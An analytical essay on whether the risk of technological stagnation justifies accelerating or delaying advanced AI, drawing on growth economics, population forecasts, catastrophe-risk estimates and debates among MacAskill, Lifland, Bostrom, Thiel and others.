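# What decides whether the risk of stagnation justifies faster AI development

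## The argument for speed, the argument for caution, and what they disagree about

Technological stagnation is a long period in which technological progress and growth in output per person fall to near zero for reasons other than a global catastrophe. Some philosophers and investors fear that the world is heading into one, and a number of them think the way out is advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that can do most scientific and economic work at least as well as people. They see stagnation as a reason for acceleration, which means making advanced AI arrive earlier than it otherwise would. Their opponents think AI could kill everyone or ruin the future for good. These opponents prefer delay, which means making advanced AI arrive later, and some of them want a pause, which is a deliberate delay.

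The two fears are compatible, and many people in the debate hold both. They disagree mostly about how likely each disaster is, how bad it would be, and how much changing when AI arrives would alter either.

### The two arguments

The stagnation argument for faster AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress in science and technology is slowing, and without some new source of ideas it will come close to a halt.
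2. A stalled world is bad for the people in it, or dangerous, or both.
3. Advanced AI would restart progress, and little else is likely to.
4. So advanced AI should come sooner.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that a society that stops growing slides into zero-sum thinking, then internal fighting, then collapse. He thinks that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that the first two are running out, so he looks to technology. The investor Peter Thiel reasons similarly, according to *EA as Antichrist*, an essay that reconstructs his views. (EA is effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI safety.) Thiel thinks that people who compete over a fixed stock of goods end up in conflict, so peace depends on growth, and that computing is the only field that has not slowed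 down. He accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks a society with zero growth is more dangerous.

Thiel is less sure that AI would end the stagnation. He has compared its likely effect to that of the internet in the late 1990s, which might not be enough. The events of 2026 suggest that this estimate is too low. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. But the more power AI has to restart growth, the more harm it could do, so this evidence strengthens both Thiel's case for speed and his opponents' case for caution.

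People often confuse the stagnation argument with another argument for speed that does not depend on stagnation. Andreessen holds that any slowdown of AI costs lives, because AI could have prevented some of the deaths that occur in the meantime. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay in favour of speed, likewise bases its case on faster medical progress and greater prosperity for the billions of people now alive. Delay would postpone those benefits even if ordinary science never stagnated. Showing that stagnation is unlikely therefore does not refute every argument for speed.

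The argument for caution has the same shape:

1. Advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of comparable size, with a probability too high to ignore.
2. Benefits that arrive late are still worth having, while nobody recovers from extinction.
3. Extra time before deployment allows people to make AI safer.
4. So advanced AI should come later.

People disagree about how long a delay should last. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard disaster as almost certain, want a treaty against advanced AI with no end date. Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even they seem to favour building it eventually.

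The cautious argument's weak point is its assumption that whatever people postpone will still be available later. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a short essay on technological risk, criticizes a related mistake, the belief that freezing a technology also freezes the society around it. In its example, campaigners delayed nuclear reactors, but demand for energy kept growing, so coal use increased. If a delay in AI became permanent stagnation, people would lose the benefits altogether, and the cautious argument could no longer contrast a late gain with an irrecoverable loss. The essay does not recommend speed. It treats the choice as one between two risks, and the balance between them as debatable.

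The six premises are consistent with one another. Progress may be slowing, a stagnant world may be dangerous, and AI may be both the cure for stagnation and a threat that careful work can reduce. Only the conclusions conflict, and choosing between them requires knowing how large these effects are, which neither list of premises includes.

### The dispute from 2022 to 2026

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that he did not know whether speeding up AI was good or bad, in part because speed could lower the risk of stagnation. *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a critical review, replied that he overrated stagnation, underrated the danger of AI systems taking over, and should have counted faster AI as harmful. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months, and even people who thought AI might destroy the world disagreed about whether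 a pause would help. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Amodei called for slower progress that September. He repeated the call in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but rejected a halt or a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

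### Background risk and transition risk

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the patient has a 1% chance of dying in each month without surgery and that the operation kills 5% of patients. The monthly risk accumulates, so about 11% of such patients would die within a year of waiting. The operation's risk comes only once, but it is still 5% for a patient who has already waited a year.

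Surgery today carries a 5% risk of death. Now suppose a better surgeon, who loses only 2% of patients, will arrive in two months. The wait and the operation together carry a risk of about 4%, so the patient should wait. If the better surgeon were a year away, the combined risk would be about 13%.

The monthly danger corresponds to background risk, also called state risk, which is the yearly probability that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, causes an irrecoverable catastrophe while advanced AI is absent. The danger on the operating table corresponds to transition risk, which people incur once, when they enter a new technological state, however long they waited beforehand. Background risk is a reason to hurry only if successful AI would lower it, because otherwise the world would be just as exposed to war and pandemics after AI arrived.

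The patient's situation has a counterpart for each quantity that needs a symbol.

| Symbol | Quantity | Counterpart for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| P | AI catastrophe risk: the probability that deploying advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of comparable size | The chance of dying on the operating table |
| h | Background risk, for each year without advanced AI | The chance of dying during each month of waiting |
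| λ (lambda) | Rate of safety progress: the proportion by which P falls with each year of delay | How fast surgery improves |
| s | Hardening risk: the probability, for each year of delay, that the delay turns into lasting stagnation | The chance that the hospital closes in the meantime |
| L | Share of value lost: the fraction of the future's value that lasting stagnation would destroy, from 0 to 1 | How much of a good life the patient misses without the operation |
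| γ (gamma) | Utility curvature: how quickly extra consumption stops adding to wellbeing | How little further comfort adds for someone already comfortable |

Some considerations are harder to put into a single number. People may have a pure time preference, which means they give a benefit less weight only because it comes later. They also disagree about whose lives count. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, including that of people who would not otherwise exist, so the loss from extinction includes an enormous future. On the person-affecting view, as the term is used here, only effects on people who already exist count. The daily deaths from disease and ageing, about 170,000 by Bostrom's figure, then become one of the main harms of delay, although they are not part of h because they do not end humanity. According to the time of perils hypothesis, catastrophe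 risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. If that is true, it matters a great deal how long the period lasts and what prolongs it.

### Never, later, or slightly later

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from running together three comparisons:

- building advanced AI now or never building it;
- building it now or after a delay of some years;
- building it on the expected date or a few weeks or months to either side.

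The weight of stagnation depends heavily on whether the alternative is never building advanced AI or only delaying it. Suppose a future with safe advanced AI scores 100 and an AI catastrophe scores 0. Lasting stagnation destroys four fifths of the future's value (L = 0.8), which leaves a score of 20. The risk of AI catastrophe is 10% today, and safety work lowers it by a tenth of its level each year (λ = 10%). If nobody ever builds advanced AI, ordinary science has a 50% chance of stalling, and otherwise reaches the same good future more slowly. If people only delay AI, the chance that the delay turns into lasting stagnation is 0.1% a year (s = 0.1%). Background risk is set to zero. These values are illustrative, not estimates.

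| Choice | Expected score if stagnation is impossible | Expected score with the risk of stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 90 | 90 |
| Never build | 100 | 60 |
| Build in ten years | 96.5 | 95.8 |
| Build in one month | 90.09 | 90.08 |

The risk of stagnation decides whether building AI now is better than never building it. Never building AI is 10 points better if that risk is ignored, but 30 points worse if it is counted. Building AI now becomes the better choice once the chance of stagnation exceeds 12.5%. Stagnation would lose 80 points, so at 12.5% the expected loss is 10 points, the same as the loss from the risk of AI catastrophe.

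The risk of stagnation matters much less for a one-month delay. The delay gains nearly 0.09 points from safer AI and loses about 0.006 to stagnation, so the gain is about fifteen times the loss. Stagnation is as bad as before, and a world that never builds AI is as likely to stagnate, but a month of waiting makes it only very slightly more likely that AI is never built. If safety work achieved nothing, the risk of stagnation would make even this delay a net loss, though of only about 0.006 points.

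The hardening risk matters most for the ten-year delay. Raising s from 0.1% to 1% a year lowers the score for waiting ten years to 89.2, just below the score for building now, while the one-month delay stays ahead at 90.03. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is, how fast it is getting safer and how bad stagnation would be, but disagree about a ten-year moratorium because only one of them expects it to end on time.

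Arguments on both sides switch from one comparison to another. The secular version of Thiel's reasoning in *EA as Antichrist* starts from the premise that a world without growth would suffer conflict, and concludes that people should accept more technological risk "on the margin". The premise is about never having the technology, while the conclusion is about having slightly more of it or getting it slightly earlier. A cautious argument can make the opposite switch. Bostrom describes people who would respond to even a modest risk of annihilation with an indefinite moratorium. The risk is a good reason to wait while waiting makes AI safer, but the case for an indefinite moratorium also has to consider that the world might never get AI.

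*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* considers only delays of years, and states what would change its author's mind. A one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points would be clearly worthwhile, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not. Most of the proposals from Amodei and the laboratory employees also involve delays of years, or small shifts. The argument that a world without AI would be terrible has little force against these proposals until someone shows that a slowdown is likely to produce such a world.

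The analysis of small shifts also rests on an assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on when one more month of delay is worth taking, starts from a benchmark in which a laboratory pauses and then resumes the path it would have followed, at the same pace and with the same share of effort on safety, so that the delay changes only the date of each milestone. The paper points out that the benchmark fails when computing power is growing, because a laboratory that waits has more of it when work resumes. The benchmark would not hold at all for a pause that never ends. Thiel expects such a pause, because he predicts that governments will regulate or outlaw AI, as he thinks they have done with many earlier lines of innovation. If he is right, s is large and a short delay is no longer a small shift.

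## How likely stagnation is without advanced AI, and how long it would last

A permanent pause, of the kind Thiel expects, would leave the world stagnant only if growth could not continue without advanced AI. Economists have a fairly well-developed explanation of why it might not. Growth comes from new ideas, and their flow depends on how many people look for them and how much each person finds. The amount each person finds has been falling for decades. So far, growth in the number of researchers has made up for this, but that number cannot grow forever, and the world's population may start to shrink in about thirty years.

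### Research takes more and more people

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured both quantities for the United States. They measured the flow of ideas by growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. They measured research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth has fallen somewhat. Productivity growth per researcher has therefore dropped by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year.

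The factor of 41 is easy to misread because Bloom and colleagues count as one idea whatever raises productivity by a given percentage. By their measure, a team that adds the same amount to a crop yield every year becomes less productive, because that amount is a shrinking percentage of the yield. They remark that a more accurate title for their paper would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

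National figures could also mislead because people keep opening new lines of research, as they went from steam to electricity to semiconductors. If new lines made up for declining returns in old ones, the growth they brought ought to show up in total productivity too. But research within each line might be as productive as ever, with simply more lines to staff. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at single technologies. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, a fall in research productivity of 6.8% a year. The fall is about 5% a year for research on seed yields, and similar for research on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. Research productivity is also falling in more than 85% of the companies they examined.

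In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, the forecaster Eli Lifland accepts that research has become harder but doubts MacAskill's estimate of how much. MacAskill argues that research productivity must have fallen at least 500-fold since 1800, because research effort has grown at least that much while productivity growth has not risen. Lifland replies that official statistics miss much of the value of software and the internet, and that true productivity growth may be 5 to 50 times what it was, in which case research productivity has fallen only 10- to 100-fold.

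A correction that large is hard to believe. If measured growth is 1% a year, a fiftyfold correction makes true growth 50% a year, and even a fivefold one makes it 5%. Errors in national statistics also can't explain the results for chips and seeds, where the researchers measured density and yield directly. Lifland's point about new fields is stronger. Easy discoveries run out within a field, but a new field supplies more of them, as deep learning did. A long gap between new fields would look like stagnation, and nobody can forecast when the next field will open.

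### What happens when research stops expanding

A slowdown in ideas does not by itself end growth, which is the main point of *Draft for comment*, an essay explaining the work of Bloom and colleagues to non-economists. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), the researchers' results mean that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. The world has roughly managed that for a long time, and stagnation becomes a danger when it stops doing so.

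The standard way to work out what would happen then is an idea production function, a formula for how fast researchers add to knowledge. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the measurements, uses this version:

growth rate of A = a × N^c ÷ A^b

A is the stock of ideas, measured so that income per person rises in proportion to it. N is the number of people producing ideas, and a is a constant. The exponent c allows for duplicated effort. If c is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output. The exponent b describes how fast ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

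In older growth models, b is zero and a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth forever. In semi-endogenous growth theory, b is above zero, so growth stays constant only while N^c rises as fast as A^b. In the long run, ideas therefore grow at c/b times the growth rate of the number of researchers. The case studies suggest that b is about 3 if c is 1, or about 2 if c is 3/4. Either way, long-run income growth is only about a third of the growth in the number of researchers.

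The table applies the formula with b = 3 and c = 1, starting from growth of 1% a year in 2026. The paths for the number of researchers are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Number of researchers from 2026 | Growth in 2100 | Income in 2100 (2026 = 1) | Growth in 2200 | Income in 2200 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | 1% | 2.1 | 1% | 5.7 |
| Grows 3% a year until 2056, then shrinks 1% a year | 0.31% | 1.7 | 0.07% | 2.0 |
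| Stays constant | 0.31% | 1.5 | 0.16% | 1.8 |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 0.19% | 1.4 | 0.05% | 1.5 |

Growth in this model keeps slowing but never stops. With a constant number of researchers, income would still rise without limit. This is because ideas get harder to find as people discover others, rather than because time passes, so when research slows down, the difficulty also rises more slowly. By 2100 growth would be slow enough for many people to call it stagnation, but it would not be strictly "near zero" until the 22nd century.

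A Happier World, a video series that summarises MacAskill's book, describes the same slowdown in terms of time. On what it calls a conservative estimate, each doubling of technology takes four times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes a fixed research force 10 years, the next takes 40, then 160, then 640. A factor of four corresponds to b = 2, and a factor of eight to b = 3.

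### A shrinking population

The number of researchers has grown faster than the population because a larger share of people went into research. That share could keep rising for some decades as countries that do little research today begin to do more. But it must eventually level off, and after that the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what happens if that number falls. With a constant population ideas accumulate forever, but with a shrinking one the total ever found has an upper limit, and income per person approaches a ceiling while the population dwindles towards nothing. Jones calls this the Empty Planet. In the formula above, if productivity growth starts at g a year and the population shrinks at a rate d, income ends up at

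(1 + b × g ÷ (c × d))^(1/b)

times its present level. With g and d both at 1%, the ceiling is about 60% above today's income for b = 3 and about 90% above it for b = 2. In the older models, where b is zero, it would be 170% above.

Jones also reports that the stock of ideas takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling. The text presents those figures alongside the 1% case, but they match a population that shrinks by 0.5% a year. At 1%, the same formula gives about 49 to 73 years. The ceiling is also higher at 0.5%, roughly 90% to 150% above today's income. A faster population decline therefore makes income level off sooner and at a lower ceiling, which matters for questions about this century.

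Recent forecasts have moved closer to the population decline that Jones analyzes. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect the peak much sooner. They estimate that humanity probably fell below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant, in 2026. According to Ben Aris's report on their work, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026), they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, then decline slowly at first and faster later. In recent data, 37 countries had 9.3% fewer births than the United Nations had projected.

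Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect at most a small rebound in fertility. They guess that long-run fertility will be near 1 birth per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America, 1.5 in northern Europe, and perhaps 1.8 in very religious societies. If a generation lasts thirty years and replacement takes 2.1 births, a fertility rate of 1.8 shrinks the population by about 0.5% a year and a rate of 1.5 by about 1.1%. Jones's two rates of decline are therefore fairly mild assumptions. Financial incentives have not raised births much so far. Aris notes that Singapore has committed close to 7 billion Singapore dollars to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, after its fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025.

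Wolfgang Lutz, a demographer at IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, argues that societies can thrive with fewer births if they adapt their pension systems and invest in education and productivity. He may well be right for the next few decades. Better education could increase the number of researchers even as the population shrinks. But that increase can't continue once most people who could do research are already doing it, and Jones's result concerns the long run.

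Jones says the model is not a forecast. It leaves out some things that would make the outcome worse, such as the decay of knowledge, which would make living standards fall instead of levelling off. Jones cites Tasmania, whose small population lost technology over thousands of years. The model also leaves out three things that could prevent the Empty Planet: AI that produces ideas, medicine that cuts death rates to nearly zero, and high-fertility groups that come to make up most of the population.

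### Why MacAskill says 35% and Lifland says 5%

In an endnote to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gives a 35% chance that the world stagnates this century, and calls this the most likely of four paths. Lifland gives 5%. The combined forecast of five members of Samotsvety, a group that chooses its forecasters mainly for their past accuracy, is also 5%, with individual answers ranging from 1% to 10%. Lifland was one of the five, so the two 5% figures are not independent.

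Most of the sevenfold gap comes from different expectations about AI. Lifland's review splits each forecast into the chance of transformative AI by 2100, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and the chance of stagnation without it. Lifland puts the chance of transformative AI at 80%. MacAskill gives no figure, but Lifland infers about 33% by adding MacAskill's 30% for faster-than-exponential growth to his 3% for an AI takeover. That leaves a 67% chance of no transformative AI for MacAskill and 20% for Lifland. Dividing their overall stagnation forecasts of 35% and 5% by those figures gives the chance of stagnation without transformative AI, which is about 52% for MacAskill and 25% for Lifland.

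Swapping the parts between the two forecasters shows how much each one matters.

| | 25% chance of stagnation without AI (Lifland) | 52% chance of stagnation without AI (MacAskill) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of transformative AI (Lifland) | 5% | 10% |
| 33% chance of transformative AI (MacAskill) | 17% | 35% |

MacAskill's forecast would have dropped from 35% to about 10% if he had changed only his view of AI, and to 17% if he had changed only his view of the rest of science.

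The 25% and 52% estimates are the relevant ones for choosing between building AI and never building it, because they assume a world without AI. They differ by only a factor of two. The 5% and 35% estimates include the chance that AI arrives and prevents stagnation. Lifland's 5% is low largely because he expects no permanent ban on AI, so it doesn't show that such a ban would carry little risk of stagnation.

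Even the 25% and 52% figures do not quite fit a ban on transformative AI. In 2022, a century without it mostly meant one in which AI turned out to be too difficult, rather than one in which governments outlawed it. Governments that banned it might also suppress other technologies, which would make stagnation more likely. But researchers would presumably keep the AI tools they already had, which would make it less likely.

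The figures also depend on what counts as stagnation. Lifland reads MacAskill as meaning that growth in gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output, slows for reasons other than a global catastrophe. GDP can stay flat while people get richer, for example if income per person grows by 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1%. Under this looser definition, a 52% chance looks reasonable given the fertility forecasts. If stagnation means near-zero growth in output per person, 52% looks too high for this century. In the table of growth paths, growth would still be about 0.2% in 2100 even if the research workforce started shrinking in 2026, and the population will keep rising until at least the 2050s. Lifland's 25% seems closer under this stricter definition, and most of the risk comes after 2100.

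### How long a stagnation would last

MacAskill thinks that stagnation could last a very long time. As an illustration, he supposes a 90% chance that it lasts two centuries and a 10% chance that it lasts ten thousand years, which gives an expected length of 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years. Lifland estimates 600 years, with less than a 2% chance of ten thousand years or more.

The unlikely long case contributes 1,000 of MacAskill's 1,180 years. If its chance were 2% instead of 10%, the expected length would drop to about 400 years. So the disagreement is mainly about whether anything could stop technology from advancing for millennia. The expected length also overstates the stakes if the harm of stagnation comes from a yearly risk of extinction, because further years of stagnation do no more harm once a civilisation has died out. Lifland multiplies the sevenfold gap in probability by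 a gap of about 1.5 times in length, and concludes that MacAskill overrates the danger from stagnation roughly tenfold.

Past stagnations ended, but they were local. A Happier World gives two of MacAskill's examples: ancient Greece, where living standards rose until about 300 BC and then levelled off for a couple of centuries, and the Islamic world, where science slowed from the twelfth century. In both cases growth resumed somewhere else. MacAskill agrees that a stagnation would end if just one country restarted technological progress at any point. But he worries that there may be nowhere else left for that to happen, because the world increasingly shares a single culture. If that culture or a world government turned against science, there would be no outsiders free to restart progress.

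How long stagnation would last depends partly on how independent societies are of one another. Suppose that ten societies each have a 0.1% chance a year of restarting growth. If they act independently, the expected wait until one of them does is about a hundred years. If they all share the same culture and can only restart together, it is a thousand. Lifland thinks that cultures still differ a good deal, and puts the chance of the world becoming uniform and staying so for millennia at less than 5%. A stagnant world would also lack the advanced technology that a government would need to enforce uniformity. That seems right, since no government has yet kept even its own society unchanged for a thousand years.

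MacAskill's second reason is population decline, which makes it harder for one unusual society to restart progress alone. Lifland answers that a few cultures with high fertility would be enough, since they would eventually make up most of the population. Jones mentions the ultraorthodox community in Israel, which has had more than seven births per woman in recent decades. A group that makes up 1% of the population and grows by 2% a year, while everyone else shrinks by 1%, becomes the majority in about 150 years. But its children would have to stay in the group, and MacAskill points out that modern secular culture has already drawn some such groups towards the average. To restart progress, the children would also have to take up research.

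Jones adds a reason why waiting could be harmful. In a version of the model where society can choose its birth rate, switching to the best policy leads to lasting growth only if the switch comes early enough. In Jones's calibration, the switch comes too late once productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year. By then an extra person adds so little to knowledge that larger families no longer seem worthwhile, and even a society following the best policy lets its population decline.

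The third reason, that repeated catastrophes set civilisation back whenever it starts to recover, seems most plausible to Lifland. But it is a poor argument for general technological progress, because the obvious remedies are to prevent the catastrophes and build refuges from which people could recover. It also fits badly with a definition of stagnation that excludes global catastrophe as the cause, although catastrophes could prolong a stagnation that began for other reasons.

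Lifland thinks the main way out of stagnation would be to produce more outstanding scientists through human cloning and genetic enhancement, which are feasible or nearly so but mostly taboo. A country that did this might become a world power, so Lifland expects some country to try if stagnation looked likely. The record so far only weakly supports this, since bans on cloning people and editing heritable genes have held in most of the world, but the incentive to break them would be much stronger in a stagnant world. The first cloned scientists would also need about twenty-five years to grow up and train, which is a long time for a policy but short compared with a stagnation of centuries.

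### AI as a source of ideas

In 2026 AI systems produce research results of their own, and Amodei reports that they help to build their successors, so the assumption so far that only people produce ideas no longer holds. In Jones's formula, N can now grow while the population shrinks. In an interview with SIEPR, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones notes that AI needs no years of schooling and that anyone with the computers can run a million copies. If machines can create ideas, he says, slower population growth may not be such a problem.

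How long AI can sustain growth depends on how much of research it can do. Suppose AI does half the work in every project instantly and at no cost, and people do the other half. Each researcher then finishes twice as many projects. If research effort must keep doubling every 13 years to sustain growth, as in the past, that gain sustains it for 13 years. If AI does nine tenths of the work, output rises tenfold and the gain lasts about 43 years. Only AI that does practically all the work, including the experiments, removes this time limit. Freezing AI at its present level would therefore delay a slowdown but not prevent it.

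Economic statistics do not yet show clearly how far AI has spread. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that it rose at an annual rate of 3.6% within that quarter, but at only 0.3% in manufacturing. Quarterly figures are volatile, and output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment. The numbers are evidence against stagnation having already begun, but they do not show an AI boom. Lifland expects a long lag between better research and higher GDP.

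The progress of AI since 2022 has undermined MacAskill's 35% estimate more than any argument about research productivity has. If transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2100, MacAskill puts the chance of stagnation at 52%, and Lifland puts it at 25%. If the chance that it does arrive is now 95%, assuming nobody stops it, the overall chance of stagnation falls to 2.6% on MacAskill's figure and 1.3% on Lifland's. Stagnation has become unlikely by default. It would now mostly require people to stop AI, or AI to fail to spread from the fields where it works well to the rest of the economy.

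### Whether a delay could become permanent

Delaying advanced AI by a few years would barely slow the growth that comes from new ideas. If the number of researchers stayed constant for ten years, growth in the formula with b = 3 would fall from 1% to 0.77%, then recover once AI began contributing to research. Population will not peak for decades. The hardening risk s, the yearly chance that a delay turns into lasting stagnation, therefore comes almost entirely from politics.

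Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that this political risk is considerable. He gives a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Some of the moratoriums he cites lasted, such as the 1958 halt to nuclear tests above ground, which became a treaty in 1963, the bans on human cloning, and Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011, which grew into a complete phase-out. Others ended soon, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Barnett thinks an AI pause would tend to last because nobody can prove a new system safe, and because computing power would accumulate during the pause and make a restart look dangerous. Yet he also thinks a pause could last more than a few decades only under something like a global police state, since any country that broke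 it could become immensely rich, and he does not find a permanent pause particularly plausible. One commenter replied that states would almost certainly give up the pause rather than accept such a regime. Another replied that restrictions need not cover everything, just as a ban on nuclear tests still allows power plants. The precedents are also weaker evidence for a long AI pause than they appear, because cloning and atmospheric tests never offered a country anything like the wealth that AI might.

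Barnett's range differs from s because it includes pauses that last eleven years as well as those that last for centuries, and because a world without AI might keep growing. Converting it to s requires some invented numbers. Suppose that a planned ten-year pause has a 30% chance of becoming open-ended, that one in ten open-ended pauses lasts for centuries, and that a world without AI then stagnates with a probability between Lifland's 25% and MacAskill's 52%. The chance of lasting stagnation is between 0.75% and 1.6% for the whole pause, so s is roughly 0.1% a year. If every open-ended pause lasted for centuries, s would be ten times as high, around 1% a year.

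That tenfold difference is enough to reverse the earlier conclusion about a ten-year delay. With the same illustrative values, the delay is better than building immediately only if s is below about 0.9% a year. The most important number is therefore how often an open-ended pause becomes permanent. The historical record provides little evidence about this, because even the oldest of Barnett's moratoriums is less than seventy years old.

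## Whether slow or halted progress is itself dangerous

If a pause became permanent, the harm would depend partly on how dangerous the world is without advanced AI. A stagnant world might only be poorer than it could have been, or it might remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics until one of them ended humanity.

### How large the background risk is

Natural disasters account for very little of the danger of slow or halted progress. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the risk of one wiping out humanity is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on past natural disasters and the survival of other mammals.

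People have created much larger dangers, which are also much harder to estimate. In the best-known attempt, *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or an equally permanent loss) in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural causes together at 1 in 10,000. Without AI, the risk is about 7% a century, which makes h a little under 0.08% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a similar figure, 0.1%, from the economist Nicholas Stern.

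The philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* mentions two higher estimates. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by then. Neither is an estimate of h, because the conference's figure includes extinction caused by AI and a collapsed civilisation might recover.

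These estimates are all informed guesses, mostly by people who work on catastrophic risk because it worries them. Someone less worried might divide them by ten, which would change the total risk far more for a long stagnation than for a delay. At 0.1% a year, the chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe is about 1% over a ten-year delay and 45% over 600 years, the length of stagnation that Lifland expects. At 0.01% a year, the chances are 0.1% and 6%.

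The blogger Scott Alexander is gloomier than Ord. In a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, he put the chance at 50% or more that a world without AI would be "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a hundred years. He thought humanity would most likely kill itself with synthetic biology. If it didn't, he expected stagnation, authoritarian politics and falling fertility to impoverish the world and weaken its institutions.

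If the whole 50% represented irrecoverable catastrophes, h would be about 0.7% a year, nine times Ord's figure. But countries can recover from a decline like Venezuela's. If only half of the 50% represents extinction, h is about 0.3% a year, and the other half suggests that a stagnant world would be unpleasant to live in.

A commenter, David Mathers, checked the sources Alexander linked to and found that none of them predicted a collapse. One was about progress slowing down. Another was about cost disease, in which services such as education become more expensive as other industries become more productive. Cost disease has accompanied two centuries of growth. A third was Alexander's own article on fertility, in which he predicted that the world's population would still be growing slightly in 2100. Newer population forecasts have made that article out of date, but Mathers is right that slower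 progress is far from collapse. However, his comment doesn't address synthetic biology, the part of Alexander's guess that matters most for h.

Alexander also gives AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world. That is well below his 50% estimate for a world that never gets AI, yet he does not favour acceleration. He thinks short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer while adding little to the risk of social collapse. This is consistent with his 50% estimate, which does not cover a world where AI is only delayed.

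### Time spent at each level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn the idea of exposure into a mathematical argument. They assume the yearly risk of catastrophe, which they call the hazard rate, depends on how advanced technology is. On a graph of the hazard rate over time, the total risk X is the area under the curve, and the probability that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−X). Long-term survival is possible only if this area is finite, so the hazard rate must eventually fall towards zero.

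They then calculate the same area by adding up levels of technology instead of years:

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. Dividing by the speed gives the time humanity spends at each level, so each level adds its yearly hazard multiplied by the years spent there to the total risk. If progress is twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at every level, and the total risk halves.

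An example with invented numbers has two dangerous levels of technology. Today's level carries a hazard of 0.1% a year, and at the present pace humanity takes a hundred years to move beyond it. At the next level, many laboratories can make deadly pathogens and defences are still poor, so the hazard is 0.3% a year for another hundred years. After that, good defences remove the danger completely. The total risk X is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which gives humanity a 67% chance of surviving. At twice the pace, each level lasts fifty years, X is 0.2, and the chance rises to 82%.

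| Path | Chance of surviving 100 years | 200 years | 400 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress at the present pace | 90% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Progress at twice the pace | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Progress stops at today's level | 90% | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| Progress stops at the more dangerous level | 90% | 67% | 37% | 6% |

Faster progress looks dangerous over the first century alone, because it brings the more dangerous level forward. The benefit comes in the second century, when the fast world is already safe. For 400 years, a world that stops at today's level does no worse than one that continues at the present pace, but after that the stopped world's chances of survival keep falling towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point with a thought experiment in which a shock returns the world to 1924. The hazard was perhaps much lower then, but people would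 have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the shock recurred often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

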